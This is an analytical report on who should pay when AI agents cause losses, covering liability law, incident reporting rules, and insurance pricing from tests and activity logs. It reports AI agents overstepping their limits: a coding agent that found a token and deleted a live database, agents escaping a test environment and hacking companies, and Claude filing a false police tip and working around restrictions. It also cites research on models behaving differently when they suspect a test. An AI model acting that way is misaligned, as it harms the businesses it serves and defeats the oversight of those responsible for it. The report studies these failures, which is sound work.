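American courts have been more willing to hold a software supplier responsible for discrimination. In July 2024 a California court allowed a claim to proceed against Workday, whose software screens job applicants. Li reports that the court treated the software as an agent of the employer, so both the employer and Workday could be directly liable for discriminatory decisions. The case became a nationwide collective action in May 2025. The court has not decided whether Workday discriminated, and its 2024 ruling rests on employment law, which would not help a company that lost its data.

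The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive goes further for consumers. For products sold after 9 December 2026, it covers the destruction or corruption of data, and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability to the injured person by contract. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, so a model provider might have to pay for a fault in an agent built on its model. However, only individuals can claim, and the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. A person could therefore claim for family photographs that an agent deleted, but PocketOS and the rental businesses could not claim for their losses.

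### Who could answer for an agent

Britain's authorised self-driving entity must be able to keep the system safe and meet its obligations. Each of the three main candidates to answer for an AI agent meets only part of that requirement.

The deployer decides what the agent can reach, and so largely determines how much damage it can do. With a separate backup, PocketOS would have had a short interruption instead of a crisis. The deployer already has contracts with the people most likely to suffer a loss, and often has business insurance. *Response to Consultation*, a submission by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) to an international body of financial regulators, argues for looking at the deployment because testing the underlying model alone cannot show whether a particular business has the agent under control. AIUC has a commercial interest in such assessments, but the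 PocketOS case supports its point, since the same model with a restricted token could not have deleted the volume.

The weakness of this choice is that a deployer cannot repair the agent. If its insurer raised the premium, PocketOS could restrict the agent or stop using it, but could not make Cursor safer for anyone else.

The agent maker is the closest match to the developer of a driving system, and it can make fixes that protect many customers at once. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a user's database that Replit also hosted. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, which protected its other users too. An agent maker also sees failures across many customers, so it can recognise a pattern before any single customer could. But it may be a start-up with little money, and it doesn't control its customers' passwords or backups.

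The model provider is the candidate most likely to be able to pay. There are also few providers to regulate. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, so one improvement in training could reach most agents. But a provider sells a general-purpose model and may not know whether a customer has connected it to a calendar or a payments system. If providers had to pay for every loss, they would probably raise prices for everyone, and customers who use the model to summarise documents would subsidise those who use it to move money.

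The best arrangement would probably divide responsibility as Britain does. The deployer's insurer would pay the victim first and then recover the money from the agent maker. The agent maker would answer for the agent's design and could pursue the model provider if the model was at fault. A law would have to override the contractual limits on liability, or the insurer could recover only a year's fees. A company that builds its own agent directly on a model would have both the deployer's and the agent maker's responsibilities, as would a model provider that uses its own agent.

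Each agent would also need set limits on its use, like the places and conditions in which an automated vehicle is authorised to drive. AIUC proposes that financial firms record an "approved operating envelope" for high-risk systems, including their tools, permissions and human approvals. An agent's maker could answer for what the agent does within a declared envelope, while a deployer that gave it wider access would bear the extra risk.

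In a dispute over the PocketOS incident, Cursor could argue that PocketOS had left a powerful token where the agent could read it. PocketOS could reply that it had asked for work only in the staging environment and that the agent had searched for the token. Liability would depend on whether the deployer had granted the access or the agent had found it, just as a motor claim can depend on whether a person or the system was driving.

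### Models with no company behind the running copy

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. The developer usually cannot monitor, update or switch off a downloaded copy. Making the developer answer for every copy would be like making a carmaker answer for cars whose owners had replaced the brakes.

The agent software can be open too. OpenClaw, the agent that deleted a Meta director's inbox, ran on the user's own computer. Li reports that OpenClaw's creator announced a move to OpenAI and left the project to an open-source foundation. Someone harmed by a copy of OpenClaw running an open-weight model might find that no company supplies either the agent software or the model.

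The EU directive partly deals with this. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the whole product. A similar rule could make any business that sells an agent responsible for it, whichever model the agent runs on.

Some people and businesses assemble their own agents. A business that does this could take on the agent maker's responsibilities as well as the deployer's, but an individual may have neither money nor insurance. A fund like the Motor Insurers' Bureau could pay the victims. But a levy on premiums could not finance it, because nobody collects premiums on privately run agents or knows how many there are. A levy on cloud computing companies would miss agents running on office computers.

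### Proposals for compulsory insurance and licensing

In October 2020, the European Parliament made the most detailed official proposal for compulsory AI insurance. It would have made operators of high-risk AI systems liable without proof of fault, up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage, and required them to insure that liability. The European Commission left the insurance requirement out of its 2022 draft directive on AI liability, promising only to reconsider it later, and abandoned the draft in 2025.

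In the United States, compulsory AI insurance remains mainly an academic idea. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed it in 2024 for developers of advanced AI systems, and Trout has made a similar proposal. Both proposals are aimed at catastrophes, so the required insurance would not necessarily help a car rental business recover its bookings.

Members of Congress are considering proposals closer to Britain's authorisation of vehicles. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act is only a discussion draft, and the revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. None had become law by early December 2026.

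These proposals would regulate model providers, so an agent maker that bought an approved model could still give it poor instructions and excessive permissions. The EU's AI Act also requires many providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative there whom regulators can contact, but this requirement does not create an insurer that must pay victims first.

### What companies must report

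Whoever is liable, an insurer also needs to know how often agents fail. Current reporting laws cover the developers of the most powerful models and were written with disasters in mind.

| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Frontier model developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
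| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier model developers | Essentially the same incidents | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |

Illinois will also have a 72-hour rule from January 2027. California's definition covers deaths and injuries caused by losing control of a model or by tampering with its weights. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely are covered too. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concluded that no case of an AI agent breaking out of its intended limits had yet clearly met the threshold in the state laws.

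The PocketOS deletion fell far short of that threshold, since nobody was hurt and the damage was a tiny fraction of $1 billion. PocketOS and Railway, the first companies to learn of the loss, had no duty under these laws because they do not develop frontier models. By contrast, a company running driverless taxis must tell NHTSA about a crash that causes little more than $1,000 of damage.

The European definition is wider but less certain. It covers death and injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported this to the EU's AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta explain that OpenAI may not have had to report the hack at all,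 because the Commission's guidance, which counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, is not binding.

Where no law clearly requires companies to report an incident, they decide when to disclose it. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and disclosed it after a newspaper asked for comment.

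In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, told companies to disclose incidents immediately. Its statement called this "not optional" but named no penalty (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). Three federal agencies then published voluntary guidance with a more useful definition. Under that guidance, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer, and the guidance also covers near misses.

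The PocketOS case arguably fits that definition, since the company's agent broke standing instructions against destructive commands. But the guidance is for developers training and testing advanced agents, so it would not have led a customer to report the case.

Public databases fill some of the gap. The OECD and the AI Incident Database both recorded the deletion from press coverage, the latter as *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026). Crane's post about it had received more than 6.8 million views, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. A company that quietly restored its data would appear in neither database. An underwriter relying on them would therefore miss routine deletions, which may account for most claims.

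### What Anthropic found in its own records

Developers can find incidents that no victim would report. On 18 July 2026, during an automated test, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

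The police website marked the tip as spam, so no detective saw it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of it when the company notified them on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

Submission to discovery: 18 July to 28 September, 72 days

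Discovery to notification: 28 September to 7 October, 9 days

Of the 81-day delay, 72 days passed before Anthropic knew there was anything to report. California's 15-day limit runs from discovery, so Anthropic would have met it if the law had covered this kind of incident. It would have missed a 72-hour limit by six days. Even a requirement to report immediately on discovery would have shortened the delay by only nine days. To shorten the rest, a rule would have to require companies to search their logs regularly.

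Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after the company told the police, describes other incidents in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its web access. Anthropic judged that these incidents had "minimal real-world impact". It attributed most of them to what it calls persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. The PocketOS agent behaved similarly when its login failed, so an insurer could use reports of harmless test incidents to learn about a cause of expensive ones.

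Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This makes the incidents in its report harder to check or count. The claim that an Anthropic model submitted 20 visa applications, one in May and 19 in August, comes from a State Department official quoted by Curi and colleagues. The report also covers only Anthropic's tests and internal use, not losses among paying customers.

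A company can also miss incidents while searching in good faith. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, or records of Claude's actions, and in July 2026 disclosed three cases in which the model had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In August it found a fourth case, from January, in a set of relevant transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

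These figures look like the start of an incident rate, but they produce very different answers:

3 incidents in 141,000 transcripts: one in 47,000

4 incidents in 481 million transcripts: one in 120 million

The first search covered cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. The second covered many records in which it probably could not have. Dividing by all 481 million records is like judging how taxis behave around school buses by including rides on streets that have none.

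Companies also have reasons not to search too hard for failures or describe them too frankly. Hoefer warns that a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor show what a company knew and when. In November 2026 the White House task force urged agencies to limit regulatory penalties for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Trout and colleagues favour compulsory disclosure of severe incidents and, for the rest, a voluntary, anonymous database modelled on NASA's system for aviation. Anonymity would encourage reports but would stop an insurer from matching them to a particular agent.

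### Dividing incidents by usage

Trout and colleagues tried to build a substitute for deaths per mile driven. They divided one index by another and found that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025.

The incident index averages four series:

- Incidents involving generative or frontier AI in the AI Incident Database, which relies on press reports and volunteers.
- Notices to OpenAI about illegal content, the company's own moderation actions, and its reports of suspected child exploitation.
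- Accounts that Anthropic banned, and its reports of suspected child exploitation.
- Lawsuits about generative or frontier AI, of which the authors counted 173 filed in those three years.

The usage index combines the number of people using Gemini and ChatGPT, daily messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text and other data models processed, and business spending on access to models. Business spending counts twice because the other series mostly reflect consumer use.

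The incident and usage indexes are averages of series that were each set to 1 in 2023 where data were available. By 2025, the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26.

3.77 ÷ 19.26 = 0.196, a fall of about 80%

They then recalculated the result with one or two series missing. Leaving out any one series put the 2025 ratio between 0.11 and 0.31, so usage grew faster than incidents in every case. Of the 45 combinations they tried, 44 showed a fall. The exception left out both the press reports and the lawsuits, and its incident index jumped to 145.8, mostly because company data for 2023 were missing. This exception also means that the result needs at least one of those two series, which depend on what journalists cover and what lawyers file.

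Underreporting could produce the same result. If databases recorded one incident in ten in 2023 but only one in fifty in 2025, the ratio would fall by 80% even if AI had become no safer. Trout and colleagues suspect that a growing share of incidents goes unreported as AI becomes routine. Other biases have the opposite effect. Company figures include harms that moderators prevented, and a company that invests in detection will find more violations.

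The only comparison that takes incidents and usage from the same company shows a much smaller fall. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only about 12%. One year of data from one company is not conclusive, but it is a reason to doubt that an 80% fall describes AI in general.

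The larger problem for an underwriter is that the index counts events such as banned accounts and copyright suits, which have little to do with the chance that a coding agent will delete a database. The paper acknowledges that its ratio does not measure the absolute level of risk or the size of losses, so an insurer cannot use it to estimate the claim frequency needed to set a premium. For that, an insurer would need data on losses and usage from the same group of similar agents.

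### What could stand in for a mile

A good unit of exposure rises in proportion to expected losses, and an insurer can measure it cheaply without relying on what the customer reports. Miles driven meet these criteria fairly well for cars. For AI agents, the choice of unit can change which customer appears riskier.

Suppose an insurer covers a group of coding agents and a group of agents that issue refunds, and each group causes four losses in a year. A tool call is one use of an outside program, such as a database or payments system.

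| | Coding agents | Refund agents | Which looks riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 20,000 | 400,000 | Coding, by 20 times |
| Tool calls | 1,000,000 | 1,600,000 | Coding, by 1.6 times |
| Hours running | 10,000 | 5,000 | Refund, by 2 times |
| Money handled | None | $20 million | No comparison possible |

Tasks are an easy unit to understand, but they vary enormously in size and are getting longer as agents improve. Losses per hour become misleading whenever a model gets faster. If an update let the coding agents do the same work in half the time, their losses per hour would double even though each job was as risky as before.

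Tool calls are closer to the moment when damage happens, and software can count them automatically. But most of them only read information. An agent can read a thousand files without changing anything, whereas PocketOS lost its data through a single call. Charging by the amount of text a model processes has a similar weakness, because an agent that checks its plan carefully before acting processes more text and would cost more to insure.

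The amount of money handled is a suitable measure of exposure for agents that issue refunds or make purchases. For other agents, the insurer has to consider what they could damage. AIUC suggests that financial firms track the number and type of financial actions an agent can take, the value and speed of its transactions, the records it can reach, and the time needed to detect and reverse a mistake. It offers these as ways to monitor risk and does not propose a universal measure. Several describe how large a loss could be more than how often losses occur, so they belong in the part of the premium calculation that covers loss size.

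The nearest equivalent to a mile driven may be an action that changes something outside the agent's test environment, such as editing a live database, sending a payment or emailing a customer. An insurer could count these actions to estimate the frequency of losses, and use the agent's permissions and the customer's backups to estimate their severity.

In an invented example, a group of similar coding agents makes 5 million changes to live systems and causes ten losses, or two per million changes. One customer's agent makes 40,000 changes a year, and the average loss is $25,000.

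Expected losses: 40,000 × 2 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.08 a year

Pure premium: 0.08 × $25,000 = $2,000 a year

If separate backups reduced the average loss to $5,000, the pure premium would fall to $400. A deployer could earn that reduction without changing the agent, and the insurer could check the backups before the policy began.

The rules for counting would need to be hard for software companies to manipulate. An agent maker could combine a hundred changes into one command and appear to have cut its customers' exposure by 99%. A mass deletion would also count the same as a spelling correction unless the insurer put them in separate classes. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers work with model providers to track customers' usage, which would be harder to understate than a figure on an application form. But a model provider may see only the agent's request to run a command, and only the company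 hosting the database may know whether the command changed live data.

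## Measuring an agent's risk from tests and activity logs

An insurer that can count an agent's changes to live systems still has to estimate how many of those changes will cause a loss. It would normally use past claims, but no body of settled claims for AI agents exists yet (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026, *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*). Instead, the insurer can test the agent before the policy starts, or study traces, which are logs of the agent's actions, tool calls and messages during past tasks.

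### What an AIUC-1 certificate involves

The July 2026 version of AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for AI agents, has 51 requirements. Most concern how a company runs its agent, including limiting the data the agent can access, naming who approves changes and planning for failures. Six require outside testing at least every three months. Testers look for successful attacks, harmful answers, answers outside the agent's job, invented facts, unsafe tool calls and any other serious risks the company has identified.

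AIUC gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. The company should restrict it to approved tools, cap its transactions and record its tool calls. A tester then tries to make it issue an unauthorised refund, open restricted data or take a decision outside its job.

The number of tests varies between certificates. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, reports 5,835 tests across 14 risk categories, with scenarios modelled on documented failures. UiPath (2026), which sells office automation software, reports more than 2,000 scenarios for a group of products.

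According to Schellman, an auditing firm, AIUC first helps the company fix gaps, then runs the technical tests, and the auditor reviews the evidence last. AIUC also accredits the auditors, issues the certificate and offers the insurance. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Fortune that independent bodies, not Toyota, crash-test cars. AIUC is independent of the companies whose agents it tests, but it earns money when they pass and buy insurance. It discloses this interest and warns that relying on a few testing companies could produce "correlated false confidence".

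### From a test score to a premium

AIUC has described the link between tests and premiums only in general terms. In July 2025, Kvist said agents that pass the audit could get better insurance terms (Goldman 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). ElevenLabs says the tests produce the "empirical risk profiles" that insurers require. Neither AIUC nor its insurers appear to have published how much a failed test adds to a premium.

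Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works for AIUC, give the fullest public account of how the link could work. Their formula multiplies severity, probability and exposure to get an expected loss. It then adjusts that figure for the agent's design, the customer's industry and the chance that one cause produces many losses. Finally, it divides the result by one minus the profit margin.

In an invented example, an agent completes 1.2 million tasks a year. Testers estimate one failure per 100,000 tasks, and each failure costs $10,000. The insurer multiplies the expected loss by 0.8 for good safeguards, 1.5 for a risky industry and 1.2 for failures that share a cause, and wants a 10% profit margin.

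Expected loss: 1,200,000 ÷ 100,000 × $10,000 = $120,000 a year

Premium: $120,000 × 0.8 × 1.5 × 1.2 ÷ 0.9 = $192,000 a year

Trout and colleagues give no values for these adjustments, and their formula leaves out the insurer's expenses. As a guide to what might be possible, they cite discounts of up to about 40% in nuclear insurance for good engineering reports and up to 25% in cyber insurance for strong security.

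Different tests inform different parts of the formula. Performance evaluations give the agent realistic tasks and measure how often it fails, which provides the probability. In red teaming, testers attack the agent to find out how much damage it can do, which helps estimate severity. Standard benchmarks allow rough comparisons between models but provide little information about one customer's agent.

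The method improves on past claims by measuring the current version of the particular agent, including its safeguards and permissions. But the formula multiplies its terms together, so if testers underestimate the failure rate tenfold, the premium will be a tenth of what the insurer needs.

### What 5,000 clean tests can prove

Even a perfect score is consistent with a wide range of failure rates. An agent that fails 0.06% of tasks would still pass all of 5,000 independent tests about one time in 20. A perfect score on 5,000 tests therefore rules out only failure rates above about 0.06%, at the 95% confidence level. Dividing three by the number of tests approximates this upper limit.

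Suppose the agent does 100,000 tasks a month and each failure costs $10,000. If it passed all 5,000 of its tests, its expected loss could be anywhere from almost nothing to $600,000 a month.

| Clean tests | Highest failure rate still consistent with them | Expected monthly loss at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.15% | $1.5 million |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | $600,000 |
| 50,000 | 0.006% | $60,000 |
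| 300,000 | 0.001% | $10,000 |

An insurer could narrow the range by giving some weight to the results of similar agents, as it would for a new taxi fleet. But several features of real testing make the range wider than the one in the table.

Many tests are variations on the same idea. If testers wrote 100 versions of each of 50 attacks, and the agent handled every version of an attack in the same way, the 5,000 tests would provide only as much evidence as 50 independent tests. Passing them all would then be consistent with a failure rate of nearly 6%.

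ElevenLabs' tests cover 14 categories of failure. If the tests were spread evenly, each category would have about 417. An agent could pass all 417 tests in a category and still have a failure rate there as high as 0.7%. That matters for unsafe tool calls, where a single mistake can destroy a database.

A company may also fix the failures and repeat the tests. The second run shows that the agent can now pass those tests, but it is weaker evidence of how the agent will perform in situations the developers have not seen.

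The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the agent's real work, which attack tests are not meant to do. They concentrate on hostile situations that may be rare in use and largely leave out the routine tasks that make up most of the agent's work. Suppose an agent performs 100,000 tasks a month, 100 of which involve an attack. If it falls for 1% of attacks and makes a costly mistake in 0.02% of ordinary tasks, it will average one successful attack and about 20 costly mistakes a month.

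Attacks: 100 × 1% = 1 failure a month

Ordinary tasks: 99,900 × 0.02% = 20 failures a month

An insurer that applied the 1% rate to every task would expect 1,000 failures instead of 21. If developers made the agent immune to attack, it would pass every attack test and still fail about 20 times a month. PocketOS lost its database during routine work, with no attacker involved.

A test result can also go out of date before the next quarterly test. AIUC recommends that financial firms reassess an agent when someone changes its model, instructions, tools, permissions or scale of use. An insurer could make reassessment a condition of the policy, but it would have to find out about the change.

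### Scoring a trace

Logs avoid one weakness of tests because they record work the agent has actually done. Xu and colleagues propose turning those logs into prices with a method they call trace-economic underwriting.

Their unit of risk combines a customer, a task and the trace of that task. The same command might overwrite a test file for one customer and a bank's payment records for another, so a price based only on the model or the agent would not reflect the difference. They use four customer profiles, with about $2,000 of assets at risk for a customer whose agent only reads documents, $12,000 for a support operation, $35,000 for a software company and $250,000 for a financial operation.

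The method first sorts each action into a class, such as reading, writing, sending a message, changing a database, moving money or deleting. It then scores the action on five features:

- irreversibility, or how hard the action is to undo
- reach, which the paper calls blast radius, such as the number of files or records affected
- uncertainty about whether the action is right
- its position in the task
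- how clearly the log would show that the agent caused a loss

Irreversibility gets special treatment:

Action score = irreversibility × weighted sum of the other four features

Reading a file has an irreversibility of 0, so it always scores 0. Irreversibility is 0.1 for editing a file with a saved history, 0.7 for deleting data that someone can restore, 0.8 for sending an email, 0.9 for completing a payment and 1 for permanently deleting data. An agent's log may not show whether deleted data can be restored. For example, PocketOS appeared to have backups until the deletion removed them too.

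The next step combines the action scores into a score for the whole trace:

Trace score = 0.6 × average action score + 0.4 × average of the worst fifth of actions

A standard curve then converts the trace score into a probability of failure. The insurer can refit this curve as it collects data on real failures. The last step calculates the expected claim:

Expected claim = probability of failure × strength of the evidence × insurer's share × average insured loss

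The insured loss is the amount left after the deductible, up to the policy limit. For a software company with $35,000 at risk, the paper's default rules give a deductible of $1,750 and a limit of $28,000. Suppose a failure has a 2% probability and would cost $20,000, the evidence score is 0.9, and the insurer pays 90% of the insured loss.

Expected claim: 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.9 × ($20,000 − $1,750) = $296

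### A dangerous action in a long log

Xu and colleagues demonstrate the scoring on an agent that repairs a date-handling bug and then updates a live database. Of the ten actions in the trace, eight change nothing and score 0, the code edit scores 0.081, and the database update scores 0.621. They estimate a 22% probability that the job fails and an expected loss of $6,453. With an allowance for very large losses, the premium for this one job is $12,324.

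The example does not follow the paper's formula. The worst fifth of the ten actions is two actions, whose scores average 0.351, but the calculation uses 0.621, the score of the worst action alone. Using the average lowers the probability of failure to about 13% and the expected loss to about $3,800.

The difference also affects whether anyone stops the update. The paper proposes an alarm that sounds when a hard-to-undo action raises the estimated probability of failure above 15%. In the published example, the alarm sounds before the agent updates the database, but under the stated formula, the probability stays below 15% and the update goes ahead.

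Longer traces make the problem worse. If the agent read 99 files and then made the same database update, the worst fifth would contain 20 actions, 19 of them harmless. The estimated probability of failure would be 5.2%, barely above the 4.7% for a trace in which the agent only reads files. A deletion like the one at PocketOS could therefore go undetected if the agent had read enough files first. An insurer could fix this by basing the alarm on the single worst action.

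### How much of the accuracy is built in

Xu and colleagues tested their prices on 25,000 simulated jobs. When every customer paid the same premium, the average difference between the premium and the expected loss was $17,700. When the researchers set premiums using the customer, task and trace, the average difference fell to $569.

A flat premium also made customers with safe jobs subsidise those with dangerous ones. The paper's assumptions about each type of task are enough to reproduce these subsidies, with the four types equally common:

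| Task | Chance of a loss | Average loss | Expected loss | Effect of a flat premium of $19,900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 15% | $501,000 | $75,200 | $55,200 too low |
| Coding | 12% | $24,300 | $2,900 | $17,000 too high |
| Web and support | 10% | $13,400 | $1,300 | $18,600 too high |
| Documents | 7% | $4,100 | $300 | $19,600 too high |

These differences match those Xu and colleagues report, and they come from the type of task alone. An insurer could remove most of the subsidy by asking customers what their agents do, without seeing any activity logs.

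The remaining gain in accuracy is partly circular. For each simulated job, the program set a hidden probability of failure. It generated the trace scores by adding a little random noise to that probability, and calculated the "true" expected loss by multiplying the same probability by an average loss. A pricing method that uses the trace scores therefore recovers a number the program put there. Real traces might contain much less information about future losses.

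The paper also uses 1,000 real traces from SWE-smith, a collection of coding agents' attempts to fix software. Xu and colleagues assigned each trace to an invented customer profile and used their own rules to calculate hypothetical losses from failures. For coding customers, pricing by trace reduced the average error from $4,067 to $271, even though they had set up the method without data on those customers. But the losses and prices depend on much of the same information, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right.

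They compared the size of their losses with those in 31 public incidents, which ranged from an award of about $800 against Air Canada to a $2.3 billion disruption of American healthcare payments. These incidents show that such losses can happen, but not how often an agent will cause them.

In an audit, a second expert reviewed suggested labels for 300 of the SWE-smith traces and left 295 unchanged. The reviewer saw the suggestions before judging the traces, which tends to increase agreement. The reviewer fully accepted the reasoning behind the loss for only 53.7% of the traces and partly accepted it for the rest. The audit gives some outside support to the rules as a sensible way to sort risky traces from safe ones, but the paper acknowledges that it cannot show the dollar amounts are right.

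### Better prices and fewer losses

More accurate prices did not reduce the worst losses, which Xu and colleagues measured as the average loss in the worst 5% of jobs. On the SWE-smith traces, this average was the same whether customers paid a flat premium or one based on their traces, because a premium pays for losses but does not prevent them.

Stopping risky actions did reduce the figure. The paper compares three ways of deciding which jobs need review before the agent continues:

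| Rule for review | Share of jobs reviewed | Average loss in the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| No review | None | About $11,000 |
| Every deletion, database change or financial action | 25.7% | $5,018 |
| A panel of AI reviewers recommends it | 51.3% | About $3,100 |
| Expected saving exceeds the cost of review | 18.8% | $3,069 |

The rule that needed the fewest reviews called for one only when the expected saving exceeded the cost, and it reduced the worst losses by 72%. The paper assumes one review costs a software company $80, so the agent would pause when a review was expected to prevent more than $80 of claims.

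Nobody reviewed these jobs. The simulation assumed that each review would prevent a set share of the loss. A careless reviewer who approved everything would prevent much less of it, so the comparison between rules is more useful than the 72%. A list of forbidden tools stops many harmless actions, such as deleting a temporary file, and misses harmful ones that use an ordinary tool.

Even an insurer that measures expected losses well needs a large safety margin. In simulations with accurate prices, premiums that included 30% of the average loss in the worst cases covered claims and running costs only 23.8% of the time. Including the full average raised that share to 79.8%, but fewer customers would buy cover at the higher price.

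### Why the agent needs a fixed role

Xu and colleagues conclude that an insurer can price an agent's risk from its activity logs only if the agent has a fixed role, meaning one kind of task, limited permissions and a history of similar jobs. For example, a refund agent that can look up orders and pay up to $200 has a fixed role, while a general assistant that can write code one day and negotiate contracts the next does not.

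They support this with a theorem about how much data an insurer needs before trace-based prices reliably beat flat ones. The required number of past jobs is proportional to the number of features that describe a trace. When an agent has a fixed role, the number of features is at most the number of feature types multiplied by the maximum number of steps. With 10 types and 50 steps, a trace has at most 500 features. With 100 types and 500 steps, it could have 50,000, and the insurer would need roughly 100 times as many past jobs, other things being equal.

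The number of jobs the insurer needs also grows with the fourth power of the largest possible claim. If that claim doubles and the traces explain the same amount of variation in losses, the insurer needs 16 times as many jobs. A policy limit caps what the insurer pays, which also makes an agent easier to price.

The theorem shows how the need for data grows, but not how many jobs are needed. It also does not rule out pricing a general-purpose agent, since software might find a few features that predict losses across many kinds of work. Xu and colleagues accept this possibility but argue against relying on it for practical reasons. If a policy does not define the agent's job, the customer cannot know which activities it covers, and a claims adjuster cannot check whether the insurer put the agent in the right group.

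Their results give another reason to assess each role separately. Among coding agents, riskier actions tended to accompany failure. In a small test of customer-service agents, the failed traces were sometimes the ones with few actions, because company rules had stopped the agent from doing what the customer needed. A scoring formula fitted to coding agents could therefore rank customer-service agents backwards.

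The theorem assumes that past and future jobs are independent and come from the same process. A new model breaks that assumption even if the agent keeps its role. Xu and colleagues therefore suggest that policies state which model version they cover and that a major upgrade trigger a new assessment.

An agent can also act outside a fixed role, as PocketOS's agent did when it found a token for live data. An insurer should therefore define the role by what the agent can do rather than by its instructions.

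This pricing method also needs logs detailed enough to check. Under AIUC-1, companies are expected to track tool calls, but they can choose whether to record the full chain of an agent's work, including the results of each call, tasks passed to other agents and human approvals. Protecting the logs from alteration is also optional. A certified agent may therefore lack the records the method needs. AIUC advises against relying on the agent's written reasoning instead, because that reasoning may not reflect the steps the agent took.

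### Do the scores predict what agents do?

There is little evidence that scores predict failure in real work. Xu and colleagues tested whether their method could identify the failed tasks among 5,000 SWE-smith traces. They measured this with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a worse score than a randomly chosen success. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

The paper's full model had an AUC of 0.637, and a small neural network had 0.676. The trace score alone, which feeds the loss formula, had an AUC of 0.548, little better than guessing. Fitting the curve that converts the trace score into a probability could not have raised its AUC to 0.637, because the curve rescales the scores without changing their order. The full model's result must therefore depend on other information, although the paper attributes it to the trace score after this fitting.

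Predicting task failure well would still not be enough to predict loss, because either can happen without the other. A coding agent that gives up on a bug has failed but may cost its owner nothing, while one that fixes the bug but also deletes a customer's records has completed the task and caused a claim.

Trout and colleagues recommend tests as an input to pricing, but they treat the tests' accuracy as unsettled and expect insurers to learn which ones are most predictive through early rounds of auditing. Incidents from 2026 suggest that tests can reveal the kinds of failure that occur in actual use, such as Claude's tendency to work around restrictions, but the tests do not give an insurer a failure rate.

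Test scores are harder to trust when models can distinguish tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell transcripts of tests from those of real use. The best model had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that models took fewer hidden, forbidden actions when they interpreted the situation as a test.

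A small difference between an agent's behaviour in tests and in real work could cause a large pricing error. Suppose an agent recognises 90% of tests and makes no mistakes in them, but fails 1% of the time when it does not recognise a test. In 5,000 tests it would fail about five times, or 0.1%. In real work, if it never suspected a test, it would fail ten times as often. At 100,000 tasks a month and $10,000 a failure, the insurer would expect monthly losses of $1 million but face $10 million. Testers can reduce this error by closely copying real tasks and surroundings, or by sampling the agent's ordinary work without warning.

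Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for pricing by technical inspection. Trout and colleagues report that claims as a share of premiums differed by 53 percentage points between the best and worst quartiles of large American cyber insurers in 2019, and by 74 points in 2020, when ransomware attacks surged. They attribute the gap to better customer selection and security requirements. But sorting insurers by their claims always produces a gap, and luck may explain part of it. The comparison also doesn't show which inspections predicted losses.

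### The study that would settle it

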